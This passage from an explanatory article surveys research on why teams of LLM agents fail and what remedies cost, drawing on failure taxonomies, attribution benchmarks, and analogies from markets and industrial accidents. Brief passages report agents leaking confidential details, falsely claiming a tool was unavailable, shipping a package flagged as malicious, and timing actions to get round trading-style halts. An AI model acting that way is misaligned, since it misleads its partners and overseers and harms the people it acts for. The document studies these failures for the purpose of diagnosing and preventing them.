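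Reading each agent's records after a failure can mislead in the same way. The two sleepers with crossed blankets could each have kept an accurate diary of the temperature they felt and every turn of the dial, and neither diary would show a mistake by its writer. An investigator would have to compare the diaries and find out how the cables ran. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore record the links between agents by logging which message triggered which agent, and whether that agent used, delayed, forwarded or dropped it. If every agent forwards a subtask, each agent's log contains only a sensible decision to pass it on, but the combined record shows that nobody did the work.

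### Types of failure in LLM teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced MAST, a widely used classification of failures. Six experts read records of 150 runs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three annotators then labelled samples separately and refined the definitions until they agreed closely. OpenAI's o1 model used those definitions to label 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks.

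| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring task requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

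Each category figure here is the sum of the shares for its individual types. Some later papers, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quote 42%, 37% and 21%, which come from an earlier set of about 200 runs.

These shares describe the systems tested better than they describe LLM teams in general. Nearly half the runs come from two frameworks that write software, and the models date from GPT-4o's generation or earlier. Compared with the experts, o1 missed about a quarter of the failures, and about one in six of its labels was wrong. Withholding information accounts for only 0.85% of failures, even though agents did badly on HiddenBench. This may be because many of the runs were on tasks such as school maths problems, where agents probably had little private information to withhold.

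Labeling a failure doesn't establish which agent was at fault. In one run, a phone agent knew what format a username had to take but didn't tell the supervising agent, which kept failing to log in and never asked why. Cemri and colleagues label this as withholding information, though either agent could have prevented it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because causes interact. Some group failures don't clearly match any single MAST type, such as a case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) where agents trying to reach a consensus anchored on a midpoint.

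### Agents with private records

MAST covers teams that work for one user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had files, tools and passwords that the others couldn't see, and the agents could communicate only by message. The paper identifies 20 types of failure from more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It makes no claims about how often each type occurs.

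Three of the types show how hard it is to assign blame:

- **False reports of missing information:** An agent working on an antitrust case wrote that an expert's report was "not provided". Another agent in the directory had it, and nobody had asked.
- **Claims that nobody checks:** An agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. Its partners accept claims like this and stop trying. In none of the runs did an agent go back to a source to check a partner's factual claim.
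- **Instructions that override evidence:** A security agent flagged a software package as malicious, but the release agent shipped it anyway.

Without a record of what each agent's machine held, an outside investigator can't tell whether an agent that answered "not provided" was being honest or lying. Good results can also hide failures. In one dispute over a service outage, both sides filed a matching $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, even though the vendor's agent had revealed confidential details about the cause.

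### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 184 failed runs for identifying which agent went wrong, and when. As in *Who Broke the System?*, the failure is attributed to the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues assume that every later action is corrected too. Read literally, this rule could pick out a harmless early slip, since the later corrections would save the run anyway. In practice, three experts looked for the most serious mistake. The labeling took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

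GPT-4o then tried to find the agent and the step in three ways. The table averages its accuracy over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Read one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

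The method that was best at finding the agent did worse than guessing at finding the step. Naming the agent is also easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent takes many turns, and an answer that picks the wrong one still counts as naming the right agent.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the scores also depend on which records are available. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that complete execution records significantly improve accuracy and that replaying runs improves it further, though the paper covers only three systems.

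There may not be a single right answer about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps they thought caused failure in 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, an expert who expects agents to search the web first may blame an agent for starting with code, while another would accept either plan. When several answers count as correct, models that try repeatedly to identify the cause match the experts much better, and In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. They are probably right, but accepting more answers also makes the test easier.

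### Testing the rules that connect agents

Blaming a step assumes that some agent's action was the problem. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, asks instead whether the system's rules for handling information worked, and which records could prove it. Han writes a "diagnostic contract" for each of four conditions:

| Condition | Violation | Records that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
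| Information arrived | An agent's input lacks something it needed and another agent had produced | What the agent actually received |
| It was admitted properly | The system accepts evidence it should reject, or counts copies of one report separately | The decision to accept each report, and the report's origin |
| It was kept current | An accepted item gets lost, goes out of date or is replaced by an older one | The shared record before and after each update |
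| It was acted on | A correct decision does not become a valid action | The action submitted, and its receipt |

Amazon's outage would fall under the third condition, since an old plan overwrote a newer one.

A contract supports a violation if every run that could have left these records broke the rule, excludes one if none did, and otherwise returns "unknown". For example, if nobody logged what an agent received, the log can't show that a report failed to arrive. Deleting records can only add to the runs that fit, so it can turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but never into the opposite verdict.

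The contracts also apply to runs that succeed. In one run, two independent sources supported the answer BETA with a weight of two each, and two copies of one news story supported DELTA with a weight of three each. The story should count only once, so BETA should win four to three. The system wrongly admitted both copies, which put DELTA ahead six to four, but the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication and answered BETA. An investigator who examined only failed runs would have missed the broken rule.

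To be certain which rule had failed, Han replayed each run up to the point where a rule applied. Han then continued the run in three versions: unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. The answer was still correct in 43 of the 72 runs with a broken admission rule. An LLM asked to diagnose the broken runs identified 26% of the broken rules from the agents' public output and 63% from internal records.

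More records didn't make the LLM cautious about what was missing. After Han deleted decisive records, it still gave a firm verdict in 576 of 768 cases. Stating the contracts in the prompt reduced this to 53 of 533, though that figure excludes many incomplete answers. The improved prompt also transferred poorly to a system that other developers had built, where deleting irrelevant records changed the LLM's verdict in 15 of 28 cases, compared with none of 287 on Han's own tasks.

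Few existing logs contain enough detail for these tests. Han applied the contracts to 156 runs from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and could not establish a violation in any of them. For 147 of the runs, every verdict was "unknown".

### When anyone in the same position would have failed

In the restaurant example, an investigator could truthfully report that the hundredth diner chose the worse restaurant. But anyone with the same evidence would have followed the 99 people ahead of her, so replacing her would not prevent the next failure.

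The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar point about industrial accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. This made the accident much worse, but it was a reasonable response to what they could see.

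Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and are so tightly coupled that one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Safety devices can make things worse by adding more parts that interact. Amazon's outage fits this well, since it began when two of the Enactor's backup copies interfered with each other.

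Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and other researchers replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and credited constant training, overlapping checks, and letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Perrow's defenders can rightly answer that a good record doesn't rule out a future accident, but this also makes his theory hard to test.

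Cemri and colleagues draw on this high-reliability research to argue that better organisation would prevent many failures of LLM teams. When they added a check against the task's overall aim to one framework, its success rate rose by a reported 15.6% with the same model. Many tasks still failed, but the improvement shows that the model's ability was not the only cause of the failures.

### One spoiled delivery, three diagnoses

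In an invented example, three LLM agents arrange to deliver vaccine to a clinic by Thursday. The stock agent knows that the vaccine must stay cold. The transport agent knows that Tuesday's van has no refrigeration and Wednesday's does. The system's rules let both agents report only which days they are available, and both truthfully report Tuesday and Wednesday. The dispatch agent could ask questions but doesn't. It books Tuesday, and the vaccine spoils.

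Suppose investigators rerun the case 20 times with no changes and 20 times with each of three changes:

| Change | Spoiled deliveries in 20 runs | Diagnosis it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | None |
| Every agent sees all the facts | 1 | Missing information |
| A more cautious model does the dispatching | 4 | The dispatch agent's mistake |
| Reports must include storage and transport conditions | 2 | A bad communication rule |

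They need repeated runs because LLM agents vary. The unchanged system succeeds one time in ten, so a single successful rerun could be luck.

Each diagnosis is correct in that the change would probably have saved the delivery. The full-information rerun shows that the agents could reason well enough, so this counts as an information failure under the two tests for sorting failures. But the rerun doesn't show which agent should have passed on what information.

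The rerun with a cautious dispatcher is the easiest to misread, so investigators should try several other models in the same role before blaming the original. If most also book Tuesday, the cautious model is the exception, and blaming the original dispatch agent would be useless. If most ask about storage first, the original was careless.

Other methods would add to the disagreement. An investigator using the earliest-mistake rule might blame the stock agent for leaving out the need for refrigeration, even though it followed its instructions. The result from Han's contracts would depend on what information the designers had listed as necessary. If they had listed only the available days, the investigator would find no violation, because the system followed its rules.

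## What reduces these failures, and what does each remedy cost?

The three diagnoses of the spoiled vaccine delivery suggest different repairs: show every agent all the facts, put a more careful agent in charge, or change the rules for what agents report. More generally, failures from partial views have four remedies: more information, better coordination, pauses that interrupt a runaway loop, and charges or limits that make agents account for their effects on others. Some evidence supports each remedy, but each can also cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent.

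### When a public signal has too much influence

Publishing more information to remedy partial views can do harm even if everyone uses it rationally, as Morris and Shin (2002) showed in *Social Value of Public Information*. In their model, many agents each choose a number, which they want to be close to both the true state of the economy and the numbers the others choose. The weight on matching the others is *r*, between 0 and 1. Matching is a zero-sum contest, so the group gains only from being close to the truth.

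Every agent sees one public signal and has one private signal, with independent errors. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Write *α* for the public signal's precision and *β* for that of each private signal. Agents who cared only about the truth would weight the two signals by *α* and *β*. In the model they choose

action = [*α* × public signal + (1 − *r*)*β* × private signal] / [*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*].

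Agents give the private signal too little weight because it predicts the others' actions less well. The table shows this effect for *r* = 0.75 and private signals with a precision of 1.

| Precision of public signal | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
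| 2 | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

A poor public signal makes the agents' choices a third less accurate than having none. In general, a small increase in precision does harm if and only if

*α*/*β* < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*).

Some readers, including *The Economist*, took this as a reason for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006) replied, in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that the condition almost never holds. The right-hand side is positive only if agents care more about matching one another than about the truth, and it never exceeds 1/8. The variance of the central bank's error would therefore have to be more than eight times that of a private agent, even though the bank spends far more on collecting data. Svensson also showed that a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

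In their published reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but added a case in which the signals share an error. A bank can publish either a precise report that contains some of the same error as the agents' private signals, or a noisier report with no shared error. If the bank's source has twice as much of the shared error as the private signals, the precise report leaves agents with an average squared error of 0.39, against 0.35 for the noisier one. If it has the same amount, which Svensson thought the sensible benchmark, the precise report does much better, at 0.20. Agents that run on the same language model may well share errors, and a report written by that model could repeat them.

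Results differ in other models. James and Lawler (2007) found that a central bank which also acts directly on its information should never disclose it. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found that when agents gain from matching one another, they respond more strongly to public information, which makes their total activity more volatile. When agents gain from differing, Morris and Shin's model predicts that they will instead put too much weight on private signals. The LLM agents that sent all their jobs to one server had no private signals, which is partly why separate random numbers helped some of them.

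On balance, the case for withholding facts is weak when a group has to find one right answer, but stronger when everyone who learns the facts would choose the same thing and it has limited capacity, as in the informational Braess paradox.

### A coordinator that sees every agent's work

A designer can give one agent a wider view instead of giving every agent more information. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a simple bound on the possible benefit. Suppose four agents each do one part of a task, each is wrong 10% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If nobody compares their work, the result is wrong 34% of the time. A coordinator that catches and fixes three-quarters of the errors reduces this to just under 10%. But if the coordinator also introduces an error in 5% of tasks, the figure rises to 14%. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent,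 which is doubtful if they share a model.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the effect on six sets of tasks. The revised paper covers 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, with nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, a final step joined the agents' answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents. All the systems had the same total reasoning budget.

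| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Success, financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| Success, planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
| Average number of turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |

Averaged over all tasks, adding a coordinator mostly offset the harm done by dividing the work. Centralised teams did much better than independent ones but no better than a single agent, which sees everything anyway, and they took almost four times as many turns as the single agent. The coordinator's wider view did reduce errors in which an agent ignored something already established, from 24.1% in independent teams to 8.3% in centralised ones.

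Whether a team helps depends mainly on the task. Financial analysis divides into filings, news and operations, which agents can study in parallel. In one Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did necessary work. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this pattern holds, stronger models will make teams less useful for tasks that one agent can see in full.

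Kim and colleagues' most quoted figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are estimates of extra work in the agents' records, not counts of wrong answers. Since a single agent failed 53% of the time, no team could have failed even twice as often. The paper reports that failed tasks increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates above imply 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* nevertheless compares 17.2 and 4.4 with its own ratios of failure probabilities. Even as a measure of extra work, 17.2 is hard to reconcile with independent teams taking only 58% more turns than a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the measure had no significant effect on success by itself.

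A coordinator also concentrates risk. All requests pass through it, so it can be overwhelmed when an event makes every agent send one at once, as happened to the service that confirmed choices for Waymo's cars. If it divides a task badly, every agent works on the wrong part. It also depends on messages that may omit information, as the summaries did in the hidden-profile experiments.

A stronger orchestrator doesn't solve this. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that the strength of the worker agents mattered more than that of the orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, strong workers succeeded 42% of the time under a weak orchestrator, compared with 32% under a strong one.

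### Training together and acting apart

Agents can also share information while they learn and then act separately. During training, a program with access to every agent's observations and actions scores how well the team did. Each agent uses the score to improve its rule for choosing actions from its own observations alone. Once trained, the agents need no coordinator or extra messages.

One common method estimates the value of each agent's options and treats the team's value as the sum. Each agent can then pick its own best option, and together these form the best joint choice. QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues published in 2018, allows combinations more complex than a sum, as long as a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. It beat separately trained agents in battles from the video game StarCraft II.

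These methods can fail when an action is good only if the partner takes it too. Suppose two agents each choose X, Y or Z. The team earns 8 if both choose X, loses 12 if only one does, and otherwise earns nothing. While the agents explore at random, X earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.3, and Y and Z each average −4. A method that adds up separate values therefore teaches both agents to avoid X, and they earn 0 instead of 8, even though the training program had data on every outcome.

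The beer game gives some evidence that training together helps language models, since training helped Qwen-3 4B only when one model learned from all four positions. The drawback is that agents learn habits suited to the partners and conditions in training, so they may do badly with an unfamiliar agent that has learned different habits, like the language models that disagreed about what a light meant. Training together also requires somebody with access to all the agents, so competing firms are unlikely to do it.

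### Stopping the market

A pause in trading gives people time to check the news and find money to buy with. After the 1987 crash, US exchanges adopted market-wide halts. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause was enough for buyers to return. Exchanges then added price bands for individual securities. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for at least five minutes.

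A limit can cause the sales it is meant to prevent. Suppose an investor needs cash today, the market is down 6%, and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 7%. If she waits, she may not be able to sell today, so she sells now at a price she would otherwise refuse. Her sale moves the market closer to 7% and gives the next investor the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

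A rule that China introduced in January 2016 to halt trading during sharp falls seems to have encouraged investors to sell. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main stock index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell by 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. On 7 January, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so we can't tell how much of the fall the rule caused. But after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day, so investors had reason to sell quickly.

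US limits in March 2020 were further apart, and the results were better. The S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days but never reached the second limit, closing down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. A review group set up by the exchanges judged that the halts had calmed trading and found no clear sign of a magnet effect. But nobody can know what would have happened without the halts, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

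Price bands caused a different problem on 24 August 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities that day, many of them funds that hold a basket of shares. Arbitrageurs, who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, couldn't trade safely when some of those shares had not opened or had stopped trading. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings. Each band worked as its designers intended for one security, but together the halts removed prices that traders needed to value other securities.

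### Would pauses work for AI agents?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, proposes similar limits for AI agents. In one of its examples, a seller of insurance or energy cuts its price slightly and a large number of shopping agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, and all the agents move on to the next seller. The framework suggests a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, along with monitoring that slows or stops trading when too many agents act alike. It includes no experiments, so the market evidence is the best guide to whether these limits would work.

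A pause helps only if stopping is safer than continuing. A market can close for 15 minutes with little harm, but a driverless car that stops may block the road. Something also has to change during the pause, which is doubtful if the potential buyers run on the same model as the sellers. People could intervene if the pause is long enough for them to understand what is happening, but few pauses designed for software would be that long.

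A halt must also cover every route that agents can use, or they will carry on elsewhere. Agents that can read the rules may realize they should act before the limit is reached. For limits on a shared resource, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger secret so that agents can't exploit it. Secrecy would make it harder for agents to time their actions to just before the limit, but those that know a secret limit exists might leave even earlier to be safe. Slowing agents down in stages, which China's rule did not do, gives them less reason to hurry.

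Compulsory delays could make some failures worse. In the earlier retailer example, doubling the delivery time to four weeks would raise the variance of orders from 2.12 to 3.88 times that of sales. A delay helps if it gives somebody time to stop a mistake. But if agents keep correcting while they wait, the delay makes them overcorrect more, so they need to account for actions that have not yet taken effect. Giving agents different delays would also keep them from releasing all their decisions at once.

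### Making agents pay for the delay or danger they cause

Pauses deal with a loop that has already started, but a charge can discourage agents from starting one by making them pay for the harm they cause others. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow road that takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it. They all end up on the narrow road, which then also takes 60 minutes. If only 50 used it, it would take 30 minutes, and the average journey would fall to 45 minutes. At that point, one more driver would delay the other 50 by 0.6 minutes each, or 30 minutes in total. A toll worth 30 minutes of each driver's time therefore produces the best split.

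To set the toll, a regulator must know how traffic affects journey times and how much drivers value their time. Rough estimates are enough here, because a toll 50% too low or too high would still cut the average journey to about 49 minutes and achieve three-quarters of the possible time saving. But even with the right toll, drivers on the narrow road spend 30 minutes travelling and pay the equivalent of 30 more, so they are no better off than before unless they get the money back.

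Tolls don't make identical agents split up, because the best toll makes both roads equally attractive, and agents with the same model could all choose the same one. If the toll rises the next day, they could all switch, like the shopping agents that move from seller to seller. The toll works best if agents respond gradually or have some other way to divide themselves.

A limit on quantity is safer when exceeding capacity would be disastrous. Reid and colleagues describe agents that share a daily allowance of computing requests. Each agent has a reason to use as much as it can, and all of them stall when the allowance runs out. They also cite simulations in which language models given neutral instructions quickly exhausted a renewable resource in most rounds, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Voluntary restraint does little, because less careful agents take what the others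 leave. Quotas can prevent overuse, but only if each agent has a lasting identity that others can check. Otherwise, one party can pose as many agents and claim many quotas.

Extra equity can prevent forced sales by investors who borrow only if they are allowed to use it when prices fall. If the fund in the earlier example had begun with equity of 10.9 instead of 10, while the requirement stayed at 10%, the first 1% fall would not have forced it to sell anything. But if the regulator raised the requirement to 10.9% and the fund held exactly that much, the same fall would force it to sell about 8. Raising the requirement after prices have started to fall is even worse because it forces more sales.

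A regulator also has to see positions across firms to set such a buffer. In the simplified version of Archegos, each bank expected to lose 3% if it had to sell. The average loss across all six banks and their $60 billion of shares was 18%, or $10.8 billion, but the banks held only $9 billion of protection in total. Because the last bank to sell lost 33%, even an 18% margin at every bank would have covered the losses only if the banks had shared them.

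### Who is able to act

A remedy is of little use if nobody has the authority or the information to apply it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments of AI agents by how much governance the agents have in common:

| Setting | Who makes the rules | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | It can inspect, test, limit or stop any of them |
| Several organisations share a platform | The members, by agreement | The platform can impose quotas, delays and halts, and combine members' records |
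| Open internet | Nobody | Each organisation can limit only its own agents and whom they deal with |

In the shared setting, an organisation may see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern across all the members. Reid and colleagues therefore want members to report incidents, test their agents together and contribute data to common monitoring. They would have to give up some commercial secrecy, and firms that profit from a pattern such as high prices have little reason to take part. The infrastructure for such monitoring doesn't yet exist on the open internet.

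The problem may be less urgent inside organisations than the research suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found few that were deliberately connecting their agents, apart from using coding tools that start several workers. Firms that haven't connected their agents can still use the simplest remedy, keeping a task with one agent if that agent can see all of it.

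### Which remedy for which failure

| Mechanism | A remedy that addresses it | A remedy that may worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying earlier choices | New evidence, or a first group that decides independently | An early public report that outweighs each private signal |
| Facts that only one agent holds | The exchange-then-decide protocol, or a coordinator that asks for facts | A coordinator that passes on only summaries |
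| Crowding onto one resource | Assigned roles, separate random numbers, or a charge if agents respond gradually | The same capacity report for every agent |
| Delayed feedback | Counting actions already under way, and limiting retries | A compulsory delay before every action |
| Buyers who withdraw because they can't explain a fall | A short halt followed by an auction | Separate halts that remove the prices traders need |
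| Forced selling | Equity buffers built up in advance and usable in a fall | Higher margins during the fall, or a nearby limit that ends trading for the day |
| Errors shared by agents with one model | Checks against original evidence | A coordinator that runs on the same model |
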